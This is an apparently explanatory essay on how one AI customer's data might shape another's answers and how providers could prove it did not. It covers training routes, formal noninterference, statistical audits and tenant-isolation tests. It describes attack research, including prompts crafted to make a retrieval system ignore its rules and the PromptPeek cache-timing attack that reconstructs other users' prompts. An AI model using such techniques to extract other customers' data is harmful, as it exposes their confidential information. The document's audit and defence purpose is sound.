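# Proving that one customer's data did not shape the outputs given to another customer

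## How one customer's data can reach another customer's answers

Most companies that use artificial intelligence rent it from a provider, which runs the system and usually serves all its customers with the same model on the same machines. Many providers therefore promise in their contracts that nothing one customer puts into the system will affect what another customer gets out of it. Showing afterwards that a provider kept this promise can take a great deal of work.

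Suppose two competing makers of industrial pumps, customer A and customer B, use the same AI assistant. In March, an engineer at A pastes in the drawings of an unreleased seal and asks for help with the tolerances. In September, a designer at B asks how to seal a pump under nearly the same conditions and gets a remarkably good answer. Did A's drawings influence that answer?

A wants to know because a trade secret loses its value once a rival has it. B wants to know because, if A sues, B will have to show that the design came from its own work and the model's general knowledge. The provider wants to satisfy both and keep them as customers. Auditors, regulators and judges are involved because A, B and the provider are not neutral witnesses. For pricing software, the question has already reached a court, in *Mach v. Yardi*. The programmer Simon Willison has long asked a version of the same question.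 In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) wonders whether ChatGPT could reveal plans for his company that he had discussed with it when a competitor asks, six months later, what the company will do next.

In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* reported that large companies worried about their data had begun to demand new guarantees from AI providers or to cut back their use. According to Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026), Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, pressed the AI company Anthropic for an irrevocable guarantee of zero data retention before it would offer Anthropic's models inside its own software. Under zero data retention, a provider keeps no copy of prompts and answers once it has processed them. The chip maker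 Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and relied on its own Nemotron models for internal work. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. The reporting relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and none of the companies had responded to Reuters when it published.

Part of the trouble began in June, when Anthropic started keeping 30 days of usage data from its new Fable model. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can stretch over many sessions and accounts, so the company has to store data for a while to detect it. Anthropic adds that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. It now offers to leave the stored data in a cloud account that the customer controls. Willing (2026),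 in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes this as a retreat, but it was only a partial one. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which extends to the models of November 2026, still sets a 30-day minimum as the default, though eligible customers can choose zero retention for a limited time.

Storing a customer's log for 30 days and then deleting it does not, by itself, affect anyone's answers. Customers object to retention because a provider can later use whatever it has kept, in more ways than the word "training" suggests.

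### The parts of an AI system

An AI assistant is built around a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, a very large collection of numbers set by training. During training, the provider's computers run huge quantities of text through the model and adjust the weights a little at each step to improve the predictions. Each document changes a great many weights by tiny amounts and leaves no labelled record, so nobody can open a finished model and look up whether A's drawings were used to train it.

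Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen body of text. A provider can do it for one customer alone, often by leaving the shared weights unchanged and training an adapter, a small additional set of numbers that the system loads only for that customer's requests. *Contracting for AI Model Training*, written by the law firm Venable for people who negotiate contracts, makes a similar distinction between "foundational" models, which many customers share, and "private" copies, which are trained on one customer's data and serve only that customer. The shared models are more likely to repeat one customer's text to someone else.

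When a model answers a question, a process called inference, its weights stay fixed. It computes the answer from the weights and the prompt, which consists of the question and any accompanying instructions and documents.

Much of a prompt comes from sources other than the person typing. In retrieval, software searches a document store for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. Stored memory consists of notes from earlier conversations that the system inserts into later ones. The assistant may also call a tool server, an outside program that can, for example, search the web or query a database, and the results go into the prompt too. A cache stores recent results so they don't have to be computed again. The provider also keeps logs of who sent what and when, and collects users' ratings of answers.

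Customer A's data can affect customer B's answer in two ways. It can change the model's weights, or, while the system is answering B, it can get into B's prompt or the machinery that computes the answer.

### Routes that change the model

The simplest route is training on conversations. The provider adds A's chats to the training text for its next model, which changes the model's weights, and everyone who uses that model, including B, gets answers from the changed weights. The effect lasts as long as the model stays in service, and longer if the provider builds a successor on top of it. Only the provider has a record of this, in its dataset lists and training logs. Whether A's chats are used for training depends largely on which product A bought. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company does not by default train on what business customers send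 or receive. With personal accounts for ChatGPT and for Codex, its coding assistant, OpenAI may train on the content unless the user opts out, and opting out covers only new conversations. A's business terms therefore don't cover the drawings if an engineer shares them through a personal account at work.

Ratings are a second way for a customer's data to enter training. A provider can train directly on the answers that users liked, or it can train a separate model to predict ratings and then adjust the main model towards high scores. The click itself contains almost no information, but it comes with the conversation. At OpenAI, if a business account has the feature switched on, a user who clicks "thumbs down" in the Playground, a web page for trying out models, can share the whole exchange up to that point, including uploaded files. Anthropic also stores the entire related conversation on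 its consumer plans, and its *Updates to our consumer terms* applies a five-year retention period to such feedback. Once used in training, a conversation affects the model for as long as any other training text does. Customer A may know whether it allowed the feedback button, but the provider holds the records of what happened to a conversation after the click.

Influence through aggregates is harder to trace. A provider counts which kinds of question its model gets wrong, how long sessions run and what subjects come up, and uses those counts to decide what to train next. A's usage can therefore affect the model even if none of A's sentences enter the training data. Both Anthropic and OpenAI collect metadata (data about usage) from business customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* notes that it is hard to find out exactly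 what this metadata contains. Anthropic says that it aggregates and anonymises the data and does not train on it, and OpenAI says that it uses the data only to understand how customers use its services. A count's influence is faint but can last through several generations of a model. This route into the weights leaves the poorest record of any, because a total over thousands of customers need not preserve who contributed to it.

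Contracts often mention de-identified text alongside aggregates, but de-identified text is a much more serious concern because it is the customer's own text with the names removed. Venable warns that such data can still contain confidential or valuable information. For example, the pump seal's tolerances are just as valuable to B without the engineer's name.

Finally, a provider can have one model write training material for another, such as exercises or sample dialogues. If the first model worked from A's conversations, the new text may contain A's idea but none of A's words. Training on the new text affects the second model for as long as training on the original would have. Someone could trace the new text back to A only if the provider recorded the source of each generated passage.

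The promise "We do not train on your data" plainly rules out copying A's conversations into a training set, but whether it rules out anything more depends on definitions. Ratings may count as feedback that the customer chose to give, and a contract may treat aggregates and de-identified text as the provider's own data. Venable points out that permission to "improve," "build," or "enhance" a service can authorise training without using the word. An auditor who reads only the promise about training will miss these terms. The promise also does not cover the running system.

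### Routes through the running system

In this case, A's data reaches B without changing the model's weights, through something the two customers share while the system is running. The cause is usually a fault rather than a policy, and these leaks need their own tests.

A shared document index is the most direct case. Suppose the provider stores both pump makers' files in one searchable index and relies on a filter to show each firm only its own. If the filter fails, a passage from A's drawings can end up in B's prompt, and the model will use it like any other passage. The leak lasts until someone repairs the filter or deletes the files. A retrieval log, if there is one, records which passages went into which prompt. Whoever runs the index holds the log, and that may be a software company between the customer and the model provider. Even when the filter works, A's documents can change the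 order in which B sees its own. This can happen if the search program gives rare words more weight, as many do, and measures rarity across all customers' files.

Some caches store partial computations for prompts that begin the same way, which speeds up replies and should not change their wording. Others store finished answers and return them when a new question is similar enough, so if both firms share such a cache, B could receive a reply the model wrote for A. Cache entries tend to be short-lived, and the evidence disappears with them unless the provider logged each reuse.

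Stored memory can do more lasting damage. If the system files a note from A's conversation under B's account, the note may influence B's answers until someone deletes it. The same thing happens without any software fault when a consultant works for both firms from one account. Some products let users read their stored notes, so memory is one of the few places where a customer may be able to check the record itself. The system can also load A's private adapter for B's request by mistake. B then gets answers from a model trained on A's files for as long as the mistake persists, and the provider's request log is the place to look for it.

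Batching is the least obvious route. Providers process requests from several customers at once to use their chips efficiently. The arithmetic can round slightly differently depending on what else is in the batch, and occasionally a tiny difference changes which word the model chooses. A's request may therefore alter B's answer without passing on anything A wrote. The effect ends when the answer is finished, and providers have little everyday reason to record which requests ran together. This is harmless to the pump makers, but it can break a promise that A's data has no effect of any kind on B.

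Tool servers take the data outside the provider's system. When A's assistant queries an outside search service or database, the operator of that service receives whatever the query contains. If the operator stores that data and B's assistant calls the same service, the data can come back in B's results. The operator decides how long to keep the data, and it also has the logs. Wu (2026) notes in *“We Don’t Train on Your Data” Is a Promise* that, according to OpenAI's documentation, remote tool servers have their own retention policies.

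### Proving that something did not happen

A page of A's drawings in B's answer is good evidence of a leak. Finding nothing of A's in B's answers is much weaker evidence that there was no leak, because a later answer might contain some of A's data, and because that data can influence the model's weights without being quoted in an answer. A dispute over a mathematical proof illustrates the problem.

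On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had been working on closely related results and had put their drafts into Codex. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that Buckmaster was concerned that this private material had played a role. In his account, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, he asked whether the model had been trained on their Codex sessions or had access to them, was told that it did not look up user data, then asked again about training and got no answer. He also wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and was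 not accusing anyone.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that neither the company's researchers nor its AI agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that no one had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It adds that OpenAI could not rule out, though it thought this unlikely, that de-identified data from their usage had helped improve its models. The denial therefore covers people and programs looking at the drafts, but not influence through the models' weights. A day later OpenAI went further, telling the *New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training. According to Willison, the project lasted almost a year and the breakthrough came on 15 August, so the stronger statement covers the breakthrough but not most of the work that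 led up to it.

OpenAI also pointed out that the two proofs differ significantly. That makes copying less likely but does not exclude influence, since a hint about method can lead to a different theorem. Similar proofs would not have established that customer data was used, either. OpenAI says it began the effort after hearing a rumour that two famous problems had been solved, and a rumour can lead a rival to the same approach without any customer data.

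Buckmaster could only ask. As Wu observes, large customers can get administrative logs, contractual commitments and sometimes third-party audit reports, but none of these lets them run a query inside the provider's systems. In the pump makers' case, A has a copy of what it sent and B has a copy of what it received. The provider has nearly everything in between: the training sets, the retrieval and cache logs, and the lists of staff who opened a customer's records. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* explains that the company keeps such lists itself. Stricter privacy terms do not always help A. A provider that deletes A's prompts at once cannot train on them, but it also cannot compare them with its training data later unless A kept copies and the provider is willing to search for them. In the Navier–Stokes dispute, the company that first said it could not rule out an influence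 also held the records.

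## Stating exactly what is to be proved

A provider who promises that customer A's data did not shape customer B's answers may mean at least five different things. Some are far easier to prove than others, and a provider can keep one of these promises while breaking another. Whoever has to prove the promise was kept, or judge the proof, should settle which one is meant before collecting evidence.

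Non-use means that the provider never used A's data in anything that helps to produce B's answers. In the pump makers' case, this would mean that A's drawings did not go into any training set, shared index or cache, or into any statistic that guided the next model. This claim is about the history of the data, so an auditor can in principle check it without reading any of B's answers.

Non-reproduction means that B's answer does not repeat A's data, word for word or in close paraphrase. An auditor can check this by comparing just the two texts, but the comparison does not show where the answer came from.

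There is no leave-out effect if removing A's data would not have changed B's answer. To check this, the auditor compares the answer B received with the one B would have received from a model trained without A's data, or from the same model with A's files removed from the index.

Noninterference is stricter. It requires that B's answer would have been the same whatever A's data had been, even if A had supplied different drawings or none.

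Bounded influence allows some effect but caps it. A provider might guarantee that no customer can change a suggested price by more than $10,000, or it might limit how much the probabilities of B's possible answers can change, as differential privacy does with its parameters ε and δ.

### What noninterference requires

The idea comes from computer security. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, describe a computer system as a machine that receives a sequence of commands, each from a particular user, and shows each user some output. Call the whole sequence w, and let w′ be the same sequence with all of A's commands struck out. A does not interfere with B if, for every possible w,

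B's output after w = B's output after w′.

The equation must hold for every possible history w. If two histories differ only in what A did, removing A's commands leaves the same sequence in both, so B's output must also be the same and nothing A did affected it. A leave-out test checks the equation only for the history that actually occurred.

Older security rules listed who may open which file. Rushby (1992) points out in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* that a perverse system can obey such rules fully and still be obviously insecure. For example, an AI provider could enforce file permissions perfectly and still have a cache that gives customer A's answers to customer B. Noninterference rules out the leak, whatever mechanism causes it.

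Nobody can test every possible history, but Rushby proves that three conditions on single steps are enough to establish noninterference. If two states of the machine look alike to B, they must give B the same output. If the same command arrives in two states that look alike to B, the resulting states must still look alike to B. And no command from A may change how the state looks to B. Engineers can check these conditions against the program, one kind of command at a time, so noninterference can be proved about software. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) extends the approach to AI agents. It has a noninterference theorem for every agent written in its small language, in which calling a language model is one of the operations. The theorem covers the programs that call the model, but not whatever shaped the model's weights.

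Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so B's answer can differ between two identical requests. The natural fix is to require that nothing A does changes the probability of anything B might see. According to *Formal Verification of Differential Privacy for Interactive Systems* (2011), many regard this requirement as too strong in practice. If a provider processes A's and B's requests in one batch, rounding alone could violate it.

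Goguen and Meseguer say that their definition does not cover what users learn outside the system, such as what an engineer remembers after leaving A for B. It also does not cover what B can work out from information B is allowed to have.

### Which claims imply which

Non-use implies noninterference, provided that "use" covers every route, including statistics and shared machinery. Noninterference implies no leave-out effect, because it covers the case where A has no data. A leave-out effect of zero is within any bound.

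These implications do not hold in reverse. A provider that scans A's prompts for signs of abuse, but keeps the results away from everything that serves B, has used A's data without affecting B. A leave-out effect of zero does not establish noninterference, as the duplicate facts discussed below show, and a small effect need not be zero.

A measured bound applies only to the data that customers actually supplied. Differential privacy gives a stronger bound, because it limits the effect of a unit of data for every dataset that customers might have supplied. It is a relaxed form of noninterference. *Prospect Theoretic Analysis of Privacy-Preserving Mechanism* (2019) describes the extreme case, in which ε is 0 and two databases that differ in one entry give exactly the same distribution of outputs.

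Non-reproduction does not imply any of the others, and none of them implies it. A model can learn A's method and express it in new words. B can also receive a sentence that appears in A's document but that the model learned from a public handbook.

### Three hard cases

The claims differ most clearly in three situations. In the first, A and a third customer, C, supply the same fact, and the model includes it in an answer to B. In the second, A's data enters B's answer only as part of an average. In the third, the provider has never used A's data, but B's answer resembles A's document because both draw on the same public source.

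| Claim | Same fact from A and C | A's data in an average | Shared public source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-use | False | False | True |
| Non-reproduction | False | True | False |
| No leave-out effect | True | False | True |
| Noninterference | False | False | True |
| Bounded influence | True for removing A alone | True if the provider caps each figure | True |

Suppose that A and C have each measured the temperature at which a seal compound fails, 214 °C, and that no public source gives it. The model learns the figure from both customers' files and outputs it to B. B would still get 214 °C if either file were removed, so each customer's leave-out effect is zero, although the model would not have learned the figure if both files were removed. Noninterference fails, because if A's file had given 190 °C, the model would have been given two conflicting figures and B might have received a different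 one.

This is a general weakness of removing one thing at a time. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves that when at least two training examples cover each pattern in the data, every example has a leave-one-out value of zero. In a small worked example in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026), the only training point with a non-zero value is the one with no neighbours in its cluster. The Shapley value handles duplicates better because it averages how much each item adds on arrival over all the orders in which the data could have arrived. A's file comes before C's in half of those orders and adds the whole effect in them, so each customer gets half the credit. An auditor could also remove both files together, but would first have to know that C had a copy, and only the provider can search for one.

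The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced this problem in *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co.* (1927). Sparks from a locomotive started a fire, which joined a second fire of unknown origin 940 feet from the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed the property. The court held the railway liable for the entire loss, because excusing it on account of the other fire would "make a wrongdoer a favorite of the law". The result might have differed if the second fire had been natural or much larger, but the railway had the burden of proving that. Modern American doctrine keeps the core of the rule. Sebok (2024) explains that under section 27 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, a tort is complete when two wrongful causes, each sufficient to cause the harm, injure someone at the same time. A court would have to decide whether to extend the rule from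 fires to model weights. If it did, a provider could not defend itself by showing that C's file would have produced the same answer.

For the average, suppose A and B are insurers, and a claims tool shows each customer the average settlement for one kind of injury. The 39 customers other than A average $1.18 million. A's settlement was $1.98 million, so adding it raises the average across all 40 to $1.20 million. B never sees A's figure, but the average B sees rises by $20,000. If B saw the average before and after A joined, and knows how many customers there are, B can calculate A's settlement exactly, in millions of dollars, as 40 × 1.20 − 39 × 1.18 = 1.98. Goguen and Meseguer left this kind of inference out of their definition.

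A provider with such a product cannot honestly claim noninterference, but it can make a narrower promise. Rushby studies policies that let information pass between two parties only through a named channel. Here, the provider would promise that A's data can reach B only through the averaging step. Rushby adds that specifying what the channel must do is a separate problem, so the provider also needs to bound how much one customer can change the average. If the tool limits every settlement to between $0 and $4 million, no single customer can move an average of 40 settlements by more than $100,000.

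Resemblance between two texts is misleading when both go back to a public source. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined that work in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and asked 15 models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. If one customer had written "time is a river" in a private file, finding the phrase in another customer's answer would not be evidence of a leak.

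Schaeffer and colleagues also show how much depends on the baseline. The original study compared its similarity scores with those of answers to unrelated prompts, where the median was about 0.11. They instead used pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. The median for these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them passed 0.8, the study's threshold for convergence. An auditor who finds a score of 0.8 between B's answer and A's document should therefore check what score B's question would produce without A's data. One way is to put the question to a model that cannot have seen that data, such as a version the provider finished before A uploaded anything.

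### How many training runs it takes to see an effect

Randomness in training also complicates leave-out claims about a model's weights. Training usually begins from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data give different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. On this view, the influence of A's data is the difference between the distributions with and without it.

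Suppose a model that suggests settlement figures takes the place of the insurers' average. Over many training runs, it suggests an average of $1.20 million when trained with A's data and $1.18 million when trained without it. In both cases, retraining alone makes the figure vary with a standard deviation of $0.05 million. How many training runs does an auditor need to detect the $0.02 million difference?

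If the auditor trains n models on each side and compares the two averages, the standard error of the difference is 0.05 × √(2/n). At the usual 5% significance level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. The number of runs on each side is therefore

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 / 0.02)² ≈ 98.

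Detecting an effect of $20,000 therefore takes 196 complete training runs. With 10 runs on each side, the auditor would detect it only about 15% of the time. With one run on each side, the test is almost worthless, because the model trained without A's data would suggest the higher figure in about 39% of comparisons.

Even with 196 runs, the auditor learns about the training process but very little about the one model that B used. Suppose that model suggested $1.23 million. This figure is only about 1.4 times as probable with A's data in training as without it, so nobody could infer from the answer alone whether the provider had used the data. The auditor also cannot work out from the long-run average what the same model would have suggested without A's data, because the data might have raised the figure by far more than $20,000 in one run and lowered it in another.

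An auditor can get closer to that question by pairing runs that share the same starting weights and data order. *LoRIF* (2026) did this with a small language model and 1,024 training sequences. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on everything and 50 models that each lacked one example, 2,550 runs in all. Pairing helps only if the paired models' answers are positively correlated, and an auditor can't know the correlation before measuring it. In the settlement example, a correlation of 0.9 would cut the number of pairs needed to about 10, while a correlation of zero would leave it at 98.

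A failure to find a difference needs equal care. If the two averages were exactly equal after 98 runs each, the 95% confidence interval would still extend about $14,000 in each direction. The provider could fairly claim that the average effect was smaller than that, which is bounded influence, but not that there was no effect. Halving the interval takes four times as many runs. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) gives the general rule that the number of models needed grows with the inverse square of the margin of error.

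This noise varies greatly in size between real systems. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained models repeatedly on different subsets of the same data and compared the variance due to randomness with the variance due to the choice of subset. The median ratio was 3.43 for an image classifier, 0.19 for a model that judges whether a sentence answers a question, and 0.39 for a small text generator. The noise is a more serious problem for a single example. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) reports that it often overshadows the effect of removing one example. A customer's data falls between one example and a large subset, depending on how much they supplied.

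Comparing averages can also miss an effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show a small prediction task in which removing one data point hardly moves the average prediction but sharply increases its spread. Similarly, A's data might not change the average settlement figure but make the model much more confident in it, which is useful to B. A leave-out claim should therefore name the quantity the auditor will compare.

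### Reading a published promise

Real promises rarely match one of the five claims exactly. Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other companies' data, offers AI features that run on its own models and on models from others. In its *AI Trust and Safety FAQs* (2026), last updated on 1 January, Snowflake promises that customers' data, including their inputs to the AI features and the outputs they receive, is "NOT available to other customers". It also promises not to use this data to train or fine-tune any model it offers to other customers, and to keep the data inside its security boundary.

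In its undertaking about training, Snowflake promises non-use by only one route, the training of shared models. If Snowflake keeps that promise, there is also no leave-out effect by that route. Under the AI Terms attached to its contracts, last updated in December 2025, Snowflake may still use "AI Data", meaning any inputs and outputs that do not count as customer data, to develop or improve its products once it has aggregated and anonymised the data. Snowflake could not train a shared model on these aggregates, because the terms separately forbid training on inputs and outputs, but it could use them to decide which features to change. B's answers might then depend slightly on what A and many others had asked.

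The promise that data is not available to other customers comes closest to non-reproduction, but it is about access. Snowflake must not give A's text to B, but it does not break the promise if B's answer merely resembles A's document.

Snowflake's closest statement to noninterference is its answer to whether a model might "remember" another customer's data, which says that Snowflake isolates each input and output from those of other customers. Read literally, that would rule out a leak between two customers' requests. But Snowflake does not define isolation there, and its AI Terms contain no such sentence. In Snowflake's *AI Trust and Safety FAQs* (2024), the answer covered only customer data within an input and placed the isolation "at the software level". The newer answer covers each input and output but no longer names a level that an auditor could inspect. Neither the FAQs nor the terms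 limit how much one customer's data can influence another's outputs.

The AI Terms exclude preview features, so A would need to know whether its engineers had used any. Snowflake's *Training Data Transparency* (2026) lists synthetic data among the usual training material for the models it develops, so an auditor should ask whether the model that wrote this data had worked from customers' conversations.

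Microsoft goes further for the models it sells directly through its Azure cloud. It promises not to use customer data, prompts or answers to improve its own or anyone else's products without explicit permission, and lists no exception for aggregated data there. It also describes the models as stateless, meaning that they store no prompts or answers. This applies to the weights, but the service around the models stores message histories for some features, and Microsoft may select samples of prompts for review when it suspects abuse.

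### What to fix in advance

After choosing a claim, the prover must define its scope in writing, and should do so before seeing any results, because changing almost any part of the scope afterwards can turn a failure into a success.

The unit sets how much data the claim covers at once. Suppose a provider guarantees that no single document can move a settlement figure by more than $500. If A uploaded 400 documents, together they could move it by as much as $200,000. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives advice on this in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). According to Captain Compliance's summary, *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, the safest default is to protect a person's entire data, because protecting single events can be surprisingly weak for someone who appears many times, such as a frequent buyer of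 lattes. For a promise between companies, the natural unit is the whole customer. The prover still has to say whether that includes A's subsidiaries, its contractors and its engineers' personal accounts. O'Reilly's *Eyes on the Privacy Unit* warns that a guarantee is harder to interpret when its unit does not correspond to an individual.

The claim needs to cover two periods, when A supplied the data and when B received the answers. A's engineer uploaded the drawings in March and B's designer asked in September, so a search of the summer's logs would miss the upload. OpenAI's statement in the Navier–Stokes dispute covered only two months of prompts, and a window that short can leave out a lot.

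The claim should also identify the exact model versions that answered B. It has to include the models the provider built them from and any model that wrote their training text, because A's data could have entered through any of these. If the provider loaded an adapter for B, the claim has to name that too.

In a proof of absence, the worse mistake is to miss an effect that exists, whereas a scientist looking for an effect worries most about false alarms. A provider with a weak test will miss nearly every effect and so appear to have shown that there is none. At 80% power, the settlement test still misses a real $20,000 effect one time in five. Cutting that to one in twenty takes about 162 runs on each side instead of 98. *f-INE* (2025) builds error rates into its definition of influence, which it measures by how easily someone can tell apart the results with and without a piece of data.

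Finally, the prover should name the people and systems that everyone else must trust. Goguen and Meseguer objected to exempting "trusted processes" from a system's security rules, and thought it unnecessarily dangerous to let any component operate without restrictions. Providers trust many people and systems in this way, including administrators who can open any customer's files and the software that writes the logs. If the provider alone chooses which logs an auditor sees, the auditor's conclusion depends on trusting that choice.

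## Checking separation while the system is answering

Before B's designer reads an answer, the question passes through a login system, a document search, stored memory, a cache, a batch shared with other customers' requests, and often a few outside tools. Tenant isolation is the engineering term for keeping customers separate when they share these parts. Each part needs its own kind of isolation and fails in its own way, so an auditor can check them in the order a request passes through them.

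### Login and routing

The service first checks B's password or access key and attaches a customer identity to the request. Every later part of the service uses that identity to decide which files, notes and adapters it may load. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) built a system that keeps customers' documents apart, but its guarantee holds only if the login system matches every key to the right customer. Their tests used a simple stand-in for the login system, so an auditor of a real service needs separate evidence that its login system does this correctly.

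A correct identity can still cover more than one customer. Sun and Xiao (2026) note in *Where the Savings Go* that providers tell customers apart by account, while resellers and software companies often serve many users through one account. If both pump makers use an engineering program whose maker holds the account with the AI provider, the provider sees a single customer. Even if the provider separates its accounts perfectly, A and B will not be separated from each other unless the program's maker does it or passes their identities to the provider.

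Routing faults can also be brief. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. Its servers reused a pool of connections to a shared cache. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could stay in the connection and go to the next user whose request used it. A server change that day had caused a surge in cancelled requests, so a test the week before would probably have found nothing.

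### The document index

Search software ranks passages by how well they match a question, regardless of who owns them. To measure the consequences, Arceo and Narsing created three synthetic customers with 100 documents each, on partly overlapping topics, and sent 300 questions in which one customer asked about another's documents. Checking ownership reduced the share of questions that returned at least one passage the asker had no right to see from 98–100% to zero.

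The system labels each passage with its owner at upload, and a search returns only passages whose label matches the identity attached to the request. Because the language model plays no part in this check, clever wording cannot get around it. Arceo and Narsing tried 90 prompts designed to make the system ignore its rules. Between 62% and 80% of them retrieved another customer's text without the check, and none did with it.

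If B's own program calls the checked search, someone can alter the program to call an unchecked one instead, so Arceo and Narsing run the whole loop of searching and answering on the server. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, and moving the loop to the server added about three seconds to an answer.

A filter can stop every leak and still let A's files change B's answers. Some indexes search everyone's files first and then discard the passages that B may not see, so other customers' passages take up places on the shortlist. Arceo and Narsing tested such an index and found that the share of relevant passages among the top five results fell from 100% with 100 stored passages to 0.2% with 50,000. No passage leaked, but the index broke noninterference, because other customers' uploads would have forced B's assistant to answer without B's own documents. Arceo and Narsing recommend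 indexes that apply the ownership label during the search. A separate index for each customer also removes any word statistics computed over everyone's files.

### Saved conversations and memory

Each time someone requests a stored note or conversation, the server should check that it belongs to them. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) found that llama.cpp, a popular free program for running language models, did not do this in an optional feature that saves conversations to disk and restores them later. The program checked that the caller had a valid key, but not that the conversation belonged to that caller.

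In one experiment, two clients had different valid keys, and the first client's conversation contained a canary, a unique made-up text that nobody could produce by chance (here, a random identifier). The second client then requested the first client's saved conversation and received it in all 200 trials, 50 with each of four models. When the second client asked the model to continue the restored conversation, the canary appeared in 126 of the 200 continuations.

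Two of the four models repeated the canary in every trial, a third in 25 of 50, and the fourth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, in only 1 of 50. At the fourth model's rate, 36% of 50-trial tests that checked only its answers would show no leak, even though the conversation crossed between customers every time. Auditors should therefore look for the canary in the restored state, where the data crosses, as well as in the model's answers.

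### The prompt cache

Before answering, a model processes the prompt and computes intermediate results, which can be reused for another prompt that begins with the same text. This reuse should not change the words of customer B's answer, but it makes the answer start sooner, so B can infer that someone recently sent the same text. If B suspects that customer A's prompts contain a certain passage, B may be able to test that guess.

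Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested in September and October 2024 whether 17 providers shared prompt caches between customers. They compared response times for 250 prompts that began with text another account had just sent and 250 fresh random prompts. They found caching at 8 providers, 7 of which, including OpenAI, shared a cache among all customers. OpenAI did this for a model that converts text into numbers for searching, but shared its chat model's cache only within an organisation, as Anthropic did. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues reported the results to them.

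Gu and colleagues reported caching only when a difference as large as the one they measured would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests. This threshold makes false accusations unlikely, but it does not limit the chance of missing a shared cache. The audit is therefore strong evidence that the seven providers shared caches, but much weaker evidence that the rest did not.

According to *From Models to Services* (2026), the PromptPeek attack from the 2025 paper *I Know What You Asked* reconstructed other users' prompts token by token by exploiting cache sharing in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models. Ibrahim and colleagues could tell cached from uncached prompts perfectly even over a real long-distance connection, where one model began its answer in 0.3 seconds when the prompt was cached and 3.0 seconds when it was not.

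Sun and Xiao show that delaying answers that benefit from the cache does not hide the timing difference, because when one request skips work, every request behind it in the queue moves forward. On one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models, reusing a text of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can therefore learn about the cache from the timing of other requests. Random delays helped only when they were around ten times as long as the time saved.

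Sun and Xiao also prove a general limit on how much a customer can gain from a shared cache. If ε measures how well a customer can tell whether others have sent a given text, the customer's gain from text that k other customers wrote is at most on the order of k × ε. If ε is zero, the customer gains nothing, and only the provider can benefit from the cache. The limit exists because a faster answer is evidence that someone else has sent the text.

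The usual remedy is to give each customer a separate cache. Providers can do this by mixing a secret value for each customer into the label under which they store results. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that separate caches increased the time to the first word by 2.3% to 8.9% with a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% with a 70-billion-parameter one. The increase depends on how much text customers have in common. A quarter of the text was reusable between users in one collection of chat conversations, compared with 63% in a collection of task prompts.

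If the timing of B's answers leaks information about A's prompts, a promise that B can learn nothing about those prompts is false, even though a promise about only the wording of B's answers can still hold. The written claim should specify whether the time at which an answer arrives counts as part of the output.

### The batch

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A GPU splits a long sum into blocks whose size depends on the shape of the whole batch, so the requests running beside customer B's can change the numbers computed for B. The words change only when two candidates for the next word are almost tied, and the rest of the answer then depends on which one is chosen.

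Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identified variation in batch size as the main reason AI services give different answers to identical requests even with deliberate randomness turned off. Batch size varies with the number of people using the service. The lab asked a large open model one question 1,000 times with that randomness off and got 80 different answers, which all shared the same first 102 tokens.

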